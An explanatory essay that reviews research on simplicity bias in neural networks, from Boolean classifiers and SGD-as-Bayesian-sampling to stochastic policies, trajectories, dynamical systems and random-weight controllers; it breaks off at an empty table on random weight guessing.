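# Does the simplicity bias of neural-network classifiers carry over to reinforcement-learning policies and language-model agents?

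## What the evidence from classifiers shows

A neural network computes a function from inputs to outputs, and adjustable numbers called weights determine which function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples or earn a high reward. Large networks usually have far more weights than training examples, so a vast number of functions would fit the examples equally well. Most of those functions would give wrong answers on new inputs, but the ones that training finds tend to do well. One explanation is simplicity bias, a tendency towards functions with short descriptions. Researchers use the term to describe both untrained networks, whose weights are random, and the functions that training finds. The experiments on classifiers mostly measure the bias of random weights and then test how much of the outcome of training it explains.

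A neural-network classifier sorts an input, such as a photograph, into one of a few fixed classes. An agent follows a policy, which is a function from its observations to actions or to probabilities over actions. Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the policy to increase the return, the total reward of an episode. An agent built on a language model usually starts from a base model already trained on a large amount of text. RL fine-tuning trains that model further on rewards for its own outputs, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it on given answers. KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's probabilities over outputs are from the base model's, and many training recipes penalise it.

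The classifier results can support conclusions about agents only if three conditions hold. Random weights must favour simple policies. Training must find each policy roughly as often as it would appear if we sampled weights at random and kept those that perform as well as the trained ones. And the complexity that researchers measure must be relevant to the behaviour that people care about. These conditions matter for AI safety because some arguments about which goals training selects depend on all three. According to these arguments, a simple goal takes up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find it.

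### Random weights and simple functions

The parameter-function map takes a setting of the weights, θ, to the function f_θ that the network computes with those weights. The definition comes from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Choose a distribution from which to draw the weights, say a Gaussian, and the map turns it into a distribution over functions, called the prior over functions. The prior probability of a function f is

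P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ,

where p(θ) is the density of the weights and the bracketed term equals 1 if θ computes f and 0 if it does not. In other words, P(f) is the share of random draws that give f.

Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces an object x. A string of a thousand zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a sequence of a thousand coin flips almost always has high complexity because no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. No algorithm can compute K in general, so experimenters use stand-ins such as Lempel-Ziv compression, which builds a dictionary of the patterns in a string. The string counts as simple if a small dictionary is enough to reproduce it.

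The theoretical reason to expect a simple prior is a result that Dingle, Camargo and Louis published in 2018 about maps fed with random inputs. Their coding-theorem bound caps the probability of each output x:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x)+b).

The constant a sets how steeply the cap on an output's probability falls as the output's complexity rises. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the cap; with a = 0.5, halving it takes two bits. The constant b raises or lowers the cap by the same factor for every output. Both constants depend on the map but not on the output x, so for a given map, the caps on two outputs differ only if their complexities differ. For a neural network, the random inputs are the weights and the outputs are whole functions. The bound requires that the map be simple compared with its outputs and that many inputs lead to the same output. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that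 neural networks meet these conditions. A policy's map would have to meet them too for the bound to apply.

*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) describes gaps in the bound. The rigorous proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large enough. Lempel-Ziv and similar measures also work on small systems, but this has not been fully explained. The bound implies that any bias in a map must be towards simplicity, but not that a given map is biased. Because the bound depends mostly on the function and only weakly on the network, it may also miss differences between architectures that matter in practice.

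The cleanest evidence for the bias comes from Boolean functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues took a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a single 0-or-1 output. (A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.) Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. The team drew random weights up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function came up. All the functions with high probability had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Functions that could be written as shorter Boolean formulas also tended to be more probable, and changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

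The observed frequencies in this experiment fit Zipf's law, P = 1/(r ln N), with no tuned parameters. Here r is a function's rank by frequency and N is the number of functions. If the law holds for every function, the most common one comes up about once in 89 draws and the rarest about once in 3 × 10^40. The experiment's best-known figure, that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, is an extrapolation from this fit, because ten billion draws are too few to measure a probability much below one in ten billion.

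They also tested a network closer to those used in practice, a four-layer convolutional network. They drew 250 random weight settings and recorded how each labelled 1,000 random images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. There are too many possible labellings of 1,000 images to estimate probabilities by counting repeats, so they used a Gaussian process, a model that matches random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images whose label can be changed by slightly altering the image. More probable labellings had lower ratios. I put less weight on this than on the Boolean result, because the probabilities are estimates and the ratio captures smoothness more than description length.

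Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that the bias exists in one very small network, a perceptron with a single layer that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is positive. With n binary inputs there are 2^n possible input combinations. Let t be the number of combinations for which the perceptron outputs 1. If the distribution of the weights is symmetric around zero along each axis, then every t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n). The proof treats the sizes of the weights and their signs separately. For any fixed sizes, each of the 2^n patterns of signs gives a different t, and all patterns are equally likely. But a perceptron can express only one function with t = 0 and n functions with t = 1, compared with a great many with t near the middle. With seven inputs, the function that always outputs 0 therefore has probability 1/128, each function with t = 1 has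 probability 1/896 on average, and an individual function with t near the middle is far less likely. The proof shows a bias towards functions that give the same output for nearly all input combinations, which is a narrow kind of simplicity, but it does not assume any bias to begin with.

Even if a random network is more likely to compute any given simple function than any given complex one, it may still usually compute a complex function, because complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if the prior probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues found nearly this flat distribution in ten-layer networks on the same seven-input problem. If the prior falls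 even slightly more slowly than 2^(−K), most random networks compute complex functions. An argument that training selects some simple goal therefore has to be based on how steeply the prior falls, not just on the fact that it favours simple functions.

### Whether training follows the prior

Neural networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. Nobody trains a useful network by drawing random weights until they fit the data, so extending conclusions about the prior to trained networks requires an assumption about SGD.

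Suppose we draw random weights and keep only those that classify every example in the training set S correctly. By Bayes' rule, the probability of ending with a function f that fits the examples is P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. Functions that do not fit have probability zero, and the relative odds of the others are unchanged. The posterior-sampling assumption is that training finds each function about as often as this procedure would.

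With this assumption, Valle Pérez and colleagues could turn the prior into a guarantee. For m training examples, the expected error ε on new inputs satisfies, with confidence 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

The more easily random weights fit the training data, the lower the upper bound on the network's error. For a convolutional network trained on 10,000 images in two classes, the bound was 13.4% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the true error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5% and the true error was 32.0%. Guessing gives an error of 50%, so the CIFAR-10 bound is only slightly better than chance, although the bounds do rank the datasets correctly by error.

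The same paper includes a first test of the assumption on the Boolean network. Plain SGD failed to fit the data, so the team used two variants and found close agreement with some scatter. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained a million networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and different random starting weights, to tell odd digits from even ones on 10,000 MNIST images. They identified each trained network by its answers on 100 test images, which leaves 2^100 (about 10^30) possible functions that fit the training data. They then counted how often each function appeared and compared the counts with a million samples from the corresponding Gaussian process.

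For the functions that came up often, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. By comparison, the average function had a probability of about 10^(−30). The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Average test error was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for SGD. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a recurrent network on film reviews and for a small set of radar measurements of the ionosphere. They also found it with several optimisers besides SGD, along with smaller differences that depended on the optimiser, batch size and learning rate.

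I think this is good evidence that the prior accounts for most of what training does on easy problems with two classes. However, the Gaussian process used in place of random weights is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Sampling also can't be used to learn anything precise about functions too rare to appear. SGD clearly avoids these functions, but it is a conjecture that it does so in proportion to the prior.

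Some other property of networks might also have caused the agreement by making both methods work. Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested this by changing the prior and observing the effect on training. They replaced ReLU units with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. In deep tanh networks, a wider spread of initial weights produces a "chaotic" regime, in which small changes in input cause large changes in output, and the prior's simplicity bias weakens. The team trained networks on 64 of the 128 Boolean inputs and tested them on the rest. Networks with a weight spread of 1 did well on simple target functions. Those with a spread of 8 did markedly worse and tended to settle on functions more complex than the target, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable under the prior as the average one. Both kinds of network failed on very complex targets.

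The team then predicted the complexity of the trained functions from the prior and the chance that a function with a given error rate fits all m examples. The predictions matched the trained networks well for both weight spreads. Error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 also rose with the weight spread, though those systems were too big for the full calculation.

Later research has examined more closely when random sampling and training diverge. Much of it concerns the volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022. It holds that solutions that generalise well fill more of weight space than solutions that do not. If so, even "guess and check", which draws random weights until some fit the data, should generalise. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the hypothesis makes predictions similar to those of posterior sampling. Peleg and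 Hein (2024) ran guess and check with at most 32 training examples and got worse networks than SGD gives. Yang and colleagues (2026) used far more data and found the opposite in many of their models.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied three networks, two with about 76,000 weights and a wider one with about 152,000. Each weight was either +1 or −1. They used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the weight settings that fit every training image reach each level of test accuracy. A setting chosen at random from these would almost certainly have the accuracy at which the count peaks. Results for their basic network, in per cent, were as follows.

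| Training images | MNIST: random | MNIST: SGD | Gap | Fashion-MNIST: random | Fashion-MNIST: SGD | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5 | 55.9 | 27.4 | 31.7 | 56.3 | 24.6 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 78.3 | 11.7 | 62.1 | 69.4 | 7.3 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 6.7 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 8.4 |

With 30 images, SGD does something that random sampling does not, so the prior alone cannot explain its results. The difference shrinks considerably with more data, but not steadily on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), and in the wider network it was still 10 to 12 points at 600 images. Any claim that it would vanish with tens of thousands of images, or with ordinary weights, would be a guess. The table's small-data results may be the relevant ones for agents, since an episode often yields little more than a single number as feedback.

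Theoretical results are similarly mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network as a product of matrices. It proves that guess and check gets worse as the model gets wider, until gradient descent beats it, but gets better as the model gets deeper. *Deep lifts* (2026) lists earlier proofs that randomly drawn networks generalise if they fit noiseless data from a suitable source, and takes up the harder case of deep networks with continuous weights and data that includes wrong labels.

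*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a network's initial weights still matter after a modern training run, by varying their scale in a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10. Under SGD with a low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely helped. Under Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, test accuracy varied by only 4.3 points across scales. Under a well-tuned SGD recipe, it was 94.2% with no variation across scales.

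The scale of the weights is one part of the prior, and a bias that comes from the architecture could persist when the effect of scale is gone. But the result makes the experiments with tanh networks harder to interpret, because Mingard and colleagues varied the spread of the weights in them. They offer the prior as an explanation of why large networks generalise at all, and expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from further biases that the optimiser adds.

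### Architectures that favour complex functions

Whether a neural network favours simple functions depends on its components, although the early papers can leave the impression that all networks do. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues showed this in *Neural Redshift* (2024). They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a regular grid of inputs and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern in three ways: how much high-frequency content it has, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compresses. The frequency measure later became the basis of a simplicity score for deep RL networks.

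Networks with ReLU units gave simple functions at every depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose sharply as the networks became deeper or the weights larger. Residual connections, which let a signal skip past a layer, lowered complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Width made no difference. A network built to have no preference among frequencies gave random functions that looked like white noise, and it was practically useless after training.

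These preferences carried over to trained networks. In one task, networks had to add up a list of integers and classify the sum by a modular rule. The task had three versions, whose answers alternated more and more rapidly. ReLU networks could fit the training data in every version but generalised only in the one whose answers alternated most slowly. Some networks with other units solved all three after being tuned to favour more complex functions. So a network need not prefer simple functions, and for some tasks it is better if it doesn't. An agent's network typically combines parts that favour simpler functions with parts that favour more complex ones, so one would have to measure its prior to know which it prefers overall.

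Simplicity bias can also be too strong. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes work on transformers, the architecture behind language models, that learn Boolean functions of a few relevant inputs. Their bias towards simple functions is so strong that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the transformers fail to learn.

### Complexity and behaviour

A low complexity score is not enough to tell what a network has learned. Teney and colleagues trained networks to predict a number from an image of a handwritten digit next to a band of colour. In the training images, a network could get the right answer from either the digit or the colour. The intended task was to read the digit, but networks with a prior towards low complexity relied on the colour, which was the simpler solution. Networks with a prior of intermediate complexity did best at reading the digit. The complexity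 measured in networks with random weights predicted what the trained networks would do, which supports the link between complexity and behaviour.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues followed this up in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) by having an algorithm design the network's units for each dataset. For image classification, the algorithm produced units very close to those already in use, and accuracy hardly changed. When the network had to output the value of an MNIST digit as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the algorithm produced quite different units from the same images, and the better networks computed more complex functions. Redesigned units also improved results on tables of mixed data. A policy that outputs a steering angle or a motor force is more like the number-predicting task than the classification task, so the success of simple functions in image classification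 may not carry over to it.

The scores are also incomplete. On one image dataset, networks with the same measured complexity but different units reached different accuracies. Every score also depends on the inputs on which the experimenter evaluates the function, such as 128 bit strings, 100 test digits, or a grid in the plane. A complexity score computed on such a set would not distinguish two policies that choose identical actions on all of those inputs but pursue different goals elsewhere.

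## Extending the parameter-function map to policies and sequence models

For a classifier, the obvious output to study is the function from inputs to classes. For an agent, there are at least four candidates: the action the policy takes for each observation, the probabilities it gives to the actions, the trajectory (the sequence of states and actions) it produces in an environment, and, if the agent is a language model, the text it generates. Each choice defines a different map from the weights, and the coding-theorem bound may apply to one of these maps but not to another.

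### What the bound requires

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived the bound from a way of encoding outputs. Take a map f with 2^n possible inputs. Anyone who knows f and n can run every input through the map and count how often each output occurs. A standard code then gives each output x a codeword of about −log₂ P(x) bits, so common outputs get short codewords. The codeword is enough to identify x for someone who has the map, so the shortest description of x given the map can't be much longer than the codeword. Rearranging gives

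P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n)+c),

where K(x|f,n) is the length of the shortest program that produces x with f and n already available, and c is a constant.

This inequality holds even for complicated maps. But we can replace K(x|f,n) with K(x), which does not depend on the map, only if the map is simple, meaning that K(f) + K(n) is much smaller than K(x) for typical outputs. Dingle, Camargo and Louis add four more conditions. There must be many more inputs than outputs, so that some outputs can be much more probable than others. The number of outputs must be large, and the map must be nonlinear. The map also must not produce many pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which come from a short program but look complex to a compression algorithm. The framework also assumes discrete outputs, so an experimenter has to sort continuous ones into bins.

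A counterexample from the same paper illustrates the first condition. The team multiplied strings of 32 bits by a 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s, then turned negative results into 0 and all others into 1. Over half of the inputs produced fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but an output's probability had no relation to its complexity. The entries of the matrix determined which outputs were common. When the team built each matrix by repeatedly shifting a single row, simplicity bias appeared, but only if that row was very simple.

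Fine-tuning raises the same problem. If the map's inputs are random changes to a pretrained language model, the pretrained weights are part of the map, and they hold too much information for the map to count as simple. The inequality still caps each behaviour's probability, but the cap depends on the behaviour's complexity given the pretrained model. A behaviour that needs a long description on its own may need only a short one given that model.

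The four candidate outputs meet the conditions to different degrees:

| Output | Simple map? | Many weight settings per output? | Discrete? | Evidence that random weights favour simple outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic policy | Yes, if the list of observations is simple | Yes | Yes | Proved in a narrow form for a perceptron and measured in small networks, both with two actions; argued for more actions |
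| Stochastic policy | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, but each exact policy typically has probability zero | No | Measured only as average complexity or for binned outputs |
| Trajectory | Only if the environment is also simple | Yes | Only if states and actions are | Measured in simple dynamical systems; argued for agents |
| Generated text | Yes, for random weights | Yes | Yes | Measured for strings; argued for the function from prompts to responses |

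### Deterministic policies

A deterministic policy with two actions and binary observations is a Boolean function. The seven-input network that Valle Pérez and colleagues studied could be a policy that chooses between left and right in 128 situations. Their measurements and Mingard and colleagues' proof for the perceptron therefore already cover some untrained policies.

Valle Pérez and colleagues also argue that the map remains simple as networks grow. Computing it means reading a list of weights, placing them in a fixed architecture and evaluating the network on every possible input. For a network with n binary inputs, the length of these instructions grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas a typical function takes 2^n bits to write down. The argument extends naturally to more than two actions. It is weaker if the observations are, for example, the screens that can occur in a particular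 video game, because the map would then include the list of those screens, which may take a long program to generate.

Suppose an agent moves on a 4 × 4 grid, which gives it 16 states, and can go left, right, up or down. There are 4^16 = 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, deterministic policies. Writing one out takes 2 bits per state, or 32 bits in all, and most policies have no description that is much shorter. "Always left" takes about 6 bits: 2 to name the action and 4 to say that it applies 16 times. Dingle, Camargo and Louis estimate the constant a as the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs, divided by the complexity of the most complex output. Here that is 32/32 = 1. Their default for b is 0. With these values,

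P(always left) ≤ 2^(−6) = 1/64

P(typical random table) ≤ 2^(−32) ≈ 1/4,300,000,000.

The cap for "always left" is 2^26 (about 67 million) times as high. These numbers are only illustrative, because the unknown constants in Kolmogorov complexity could easily be as large as 6 bits. Dingle, Camargo and Louis also found that simplicity bias was much less clear in very small systems.

The actual probability of "always left" depends on the network. Consider a lookup table with a separate weight for each of the 64 combinations of state and action, where the agent takes the action with the largest weight in its current state. If all the weights are independent draws from the same Gaussian, every action is equally likely to be chosen in every state, so each of the 4.3 billion policies, including "always left", has probability 2^(−32). The map is short and nonlinear, its outputs are discrete, many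 weight settings give the same policy, and the probabilities satisfy the bound, so meeting these conditions does not guarantee a simplicity bias. A network that receives the row and column as numbers is more likely to favour simple policies, because it uses the same weights in every state.

A simple policy can also have a probability far below its upper bound. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, the policy "left on dark squares, right on light ones" has a short description, but its probability is exactly zero for a single-layer network that reads the square's binary coordinates, because such a network cannot compute exclusive-or. More generally, *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that the further an output lies below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Simple inputs are rare, so these outputs have little probability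 in total. For arguments about which goals training selects, this means that a goal's simplicity does not guarantee that random weights will often produce it.

### Stochastic policies

Many RL algorithms train a policy that outputs probabilities. With two actions, the network might compute a number z and go left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the weights come from a continuous distribution, z will usually have a continuous distribution too. The chance that the probability of going left is exactly 0.7, or any other specific value, is then zero. So P(f) is zero for every individual policy, and an upper bound on it is uninformative.

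Redundancy in the weights does not solve this, because the weight settings that compute the same policy typically take up zero volume in weight space, even though there are infinitely many of them. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function unchanged.

One remedy is to round the probabilities. Rounding to tenths leaves 286 possible distributions over four actions, and therefore 286^16, or about 2^131, policies on the grid. Rounding to hundredths leaves about 2^279. A typical policy takes 131 or 279 bits to record instead of 32, so any complexity score depends on the size of the bins. Another remedy is to measure a volume, such as the share of random weights whose policy has a regret below some tolerance. The local learning coefficient describes how fast such a volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. A third option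 avoids the probabilities of single functions. *SimBa* (2024), for example, averages a simplicity score over random weights.

Even a very simple stochastic policy can produce complex behaviour. A policy that chooses each of four actions with probability 1/4 in every state has about as short a description as a policy can have. But recording each action takes 2 bits, so recording 100 steps takes about 200 bits. A cleverer code would rarely save much, because there are 2^200 equally likely action sequences and fewer than 2^190 programs shorter than 190 bits. The chance of saving more than 10 bits is therefore below one in a thousand.

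A random deterministic table takes about 32 bits to describe. If the grid itself has no randomness, the agent must return to an earlier state within 16 moves, and from then on it repeats the same loop. The record of 100 steps therefore takes at most about 32 bits, plus whatever is needed to specify the starting square, the number of steps and the rules of the grid. So the uniformly random policy is simpler than the random table, but its trajectory is more complex.

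### Trajectories and the environment

A program can reproduce a trajectory by simulating the policy and the environment together. If both are deterministic, a trajectory x of T steps satisfies

K(x) ≤ K(π) + K(E) + K(s₀) + K(T) + c,

where π is the policy, E is the environment and s₀ is the starting state. If either is random, the program also needs a record of the random outcomes.

The environment is part of the map from weights to trajectories, just as the matrix was part of the map in the counterexample. The bound therefore applies with plain K(x) only if the environment is simple compared with the trajectories. A game with few rules and many different long episodes could meet this condition, but the web or a video game with many hand-made levels probably would not. In those environments, one could expect at most a bias towards trajectories that are simple given the environment.

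Many policies can produce the same trajectory. If an agent on the 16-square grid visits only five squares, its policy for the other 11 doesn't affect its trajectory, so 4^11, or about 4.2 million, deterministic policies produce the same one. These policies may produce quite different trajectories when the agent starts elsewhere. A bias towards simple trajectories is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than a bias towards simple policies.

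In *From Parameters to Behaviors*, Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) study a closely related output, the distribution of states and actions that a policy produces over an episode. They treat it as well understood that policies with random weights tend to behave alike and often explore little, so they keep only the most unusual of the policies they sample to get a varied collection. They then train a second network to represent each policy with a few numbers. In continuous control tasks, this reduced the number of parameters by up to five orders of magnitude while retaining most of the range of behaviour. This is good evidence of redundancy but not direct evidence of simplicity bias, since a policy that needs few numbers may still need many digits in each. The team conjectures that the number of dimensions required depends on the environment's complexity and not on the size of the policy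 network.

*Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) separates the complexity of an environment from that of the policies that do well in it. Some very complex environments are easy because a very simple policy earns high rewards there. The paper therefore estimates the complexity of the policy's program, not of its actions. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) describes agents with an added preference for simple action sequences. The actions of a simulated two-legged walker became more compressible as it learned, but a regular gait is weak evidence of how the network would respond to situations the walker never meets.

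Sometimes a simple result even requires a complicated controller. An autopilot that keeps a plane level in gusty wind produces a very simple record of altitude, but only because it reacts to the gusts. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, analyses such cases for a deterministic world W and regulator R. The output x satisfies

K(x) ≤ K(W) + K(R) − M(W:R) + c,

where M(W:R) is the number of bits saved by describing the world and the regulator together. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator reduces the complexity of the output, compared with switching it off. Ruffini proves that, given the output, any particular pair of world and regulator has probability at most C × 2^(M(W:R)−Δ), where C is a constant. For a regulator that simplifies the output a great deal, pairs that share little information are therefore individually very improbable. The proof assumes that shorter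 programs are more probable to begin with, in proportion to 2^(−length). It does not establish that random network weights have such a prior.

### Measurements on dynamical systems

In a dynamical system, a fixed rule repeatedly turns the current state into the next one. Experiments that draw the system's parameters at random come closest to testing trajectories from random policies. Dingle, Camargo and Louis sampled a million settings of the 15 parameters in a model of the body's daily rhythm. For each setting, they recorded as a string whether the concentration of one product was rising or falling at each of 50 time steps. The probability of a string fell sharply as its complexity rose, and most samples produced strings whose probability was within one or two orders of magnitude of the bound.

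Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems*, studied several simpler systems. The best known is the logistic map,

x_(k+1) = μ x_k (1 − x_k),

which can settle down, oscillate or behave chaotically, depending on μ. They drew the starting value and usually μ at random, up to a million times. After discarding the first 50 steps, they wrote down the next 25 as a string, with 1 for values of at least 0.5 and 0 for the rest. In the table below, the last column converts their fitted slopes into the constant a, for which the theory predicts 1.

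| Values of μ | Mean complexity (bits) | Fitted a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 to 4 | 10.3 | 0.6 |
| 3.57 to 4 | 14.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 only | 16.4 | About 0 |
| Random strings, for comparison | 16.2 | – |

Over the full range of μ there is a clear bias, although probability falls more slowly with complexity than the theory predicts. At μ = 4 there is essentially none, even though the rule is just as short, because almost every starting value leads to chaos and all strings become about equally likely. The Gauss and sine maps also showed simplicity bias, while the Bernoulli and tent maps did not. The Bernoulli map doubles a number and keeps the fractional part, so the random digits of the starting value pass straight into the output. A map can only be biased if it discards some of the information in its inputs. By analogy, an environment that greatly magnifies small differences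 between actions could produce trajectories with no simplicity bias, even if the policies themselves had one.

The team emphasises that it has not proved a link between these patterns and the theory, but it offers a practical method for larger systems, which is to estimate how often each level of complexity occurs. This takes far fewer samples than estimating the probability of each string, because many strings have the same complexity. Mingard and colleagues estimated the same kind of distribution for Boolean functions. Researchers could do so for policies with too many states to count repeats, then compare the result with the distribution for random tables.

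Hamzi and Dingle (2024), in *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map*, added random noise at every step of the logistic map. At μ = 1, the map without noise settles at zero and gives only one string. With noise of up to 0.375 in either direction, it produced varied strings, and simple ones were clearly more probable. With too much noise, the strings become nearly as random as coin flips and the bias disappears. A stochastic policy adds noise in a similar way, so measuring its trajectories could miss a bias present in the policy.

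Real data show a similar pattern. Dingle, Kamal and Hamzi (2022), in *A Note on A Priori Forecasting and Simplicity Bias in Time Series*, converted about 36,000 economic, health and other series from the World Bank into 15-bit strings. Simple strings were more common, and complexity alone predicted with about 80% accuracy which of two strings was more common. This support is less direct because nobody knows the map that generated the data or the distribution of its inputs.

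The study also illustrates how the choice of bins changes the resulting binary string. The values 23.5, 28.1, 19.5 and 18.3 become 1100 if 1 means "above the average", but the three changes between them become 100 if 1 means "rising". Anyone who measures the complexity of a robot's movements must make a similar choice.

### Recurrent networks

*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) extends the parameter-function map to recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at every step. The map takes a network's weights to a flow, a function that gives the later state for every starting state and length of time. The paper measures the complexity of a flow by running networks with random weights from many starting states until each run settles into its long-term behaviour, then calculating the entropy of the final states. With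 the small spread of initial weights that is usual in this field, every network had zero entropy because all its runs ended at the same resting point. A larger spread gave more complex behaviour, but those networks were almost impossible to train.

This is a direct measurement of simplicity bias in a sequential system, but its definition of simplicity is unusual, because a network that reached a single resting point would have zero entropy even if its paths there were very complicated.

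The bias was also a disadvantage for the task. Many natural systems have several kinds of long-term behaviour, and networks trained on data from one kind failed to predict the others. When Göring and colleagues took networks that had correctly learned two kinds and trained them further on only one, the error on the other rose about 20-fold. They concluded that the training process contributed more to the failure than the bias of the initial weights. Networks that had learned both kinds also lay in narrower valleys of the training loss than those that had learned one, whereas we would expect wider valleys under the volume hypothesis. An agent may face a similar difficulty because it learns only from the parts of the environment it visits.

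### Generated text

An autoregressive language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. The probability that a model with random weights writes the string x = x₁ … x_T is

P(x) = ∫ [∏_(t=1)^T p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_(t−1))] p(θ) dθ.

The product is the probability that one network generates the string, and the integral averages this probability over all networks. Strings are discrete, so they can have positive probabilities even though the next-token probabilities are real numbers. To apply the bound, we can treat both the weights and the random numbers used to sample tokens as inputs to the map. The map is then deterministic, and its description is short because it consists only of the architecture and the sampling rule.

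Experiments are needed to determine whether the map is biased. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that GPT-2 favours low-complexity sequences even with random weights. If random networks instead gave nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, all strings of the same length would be about equally likely.

However, an agent's behaviour depends on its function from prompts to responses, and a bias towards simple strings does not imply a bias towards simple functions. A model that writes strings of ten characters, each 0 or 1, must have a rule for the next character after each of 1,023 possible beginnings, from the empty string to strings of nine characters. Writing any one string uses only ten of these rules. Suppose that every model writes 0 when the text so far is empty or all 0s, and otherwise uses its own fixed table of coin flips. Given an empty prompt, all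 of these models write ten 0s, so the distribution over strings is as simple as possible. But each model's function contains 1,013 random entries, and all 2^1,013 versions are equally likely. If the prompt is 1, the continuation will usually look random.

To measure the bias in the function itself, researchers would have to give each random network the same set of prompts and estimate the complexity of all its responses together, as Valle Pérez and colleagues did with the 128 inputs of their Boolean network. Covering every prompt is impossible for a language model of ordinary size, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion prompts of only two tokens.

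## Controllers with random, evolved or untrained weights

A simple way to study an agent's parameter-function map is to fill a network with random weights, let it control something and record its score. Researchers have done this with simulated carts, robot arms and video games, mostly to find out how hard the tasks are. Their experiments estimate how common good policies are in weight space. For a return threshold τ, that share is

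P(good) = ∫ 1[J(θ) ≥ τ] p(θ) dθ,

where J(θ) is the expected return of the policy with weights θ. It corresponds to P(S) for classifiers, the total prior probability of the functions that fit the training data. The integral adds up all policies that score well, simple or complex, so a large value is not in itself evidence of a simplicity bias.

### Random weight guessing

In random weight guessing, the experimenter draws all of a network's weights at random, tests the network without training it, and then repeats the process with new weights. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) applied the method to five classic control tasks. In CartPole, the controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In Pendulum, it swings up a hanging rod, and in Acrobot, a two-part arm. The other two tasks are versions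 of MountainCar, one with three actions and one with a continuous force, in which the controller rocks an underpowered car back and forth to climb out of a valley.

The team tried three architectures: a linear network with no hidden layer, a network with one hidden layer of four tanh units, and a network with two such layers. For each architecture and task, they drew 10,000 sets of weights from a standard Gaussian and ran each network for 20 episodes. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution instead made almost no difference.

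Over 3% of the linear networks solved CartPole, averaging more than 195 points out of 200. At that rate, random sampling finds its first success after about 33 draws on average (1/p for a success rate p). The results for networks with two hidden layers show that the other tasks were much harder. Only about ten of the 10,000 networks score above the 99.9th percentile.

| Task | Solved score | Best, no bias inputs | 99.9th percentile, no bias inputs | Best, with bias inputs | 99.9th percentile, with bias inputs |
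| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
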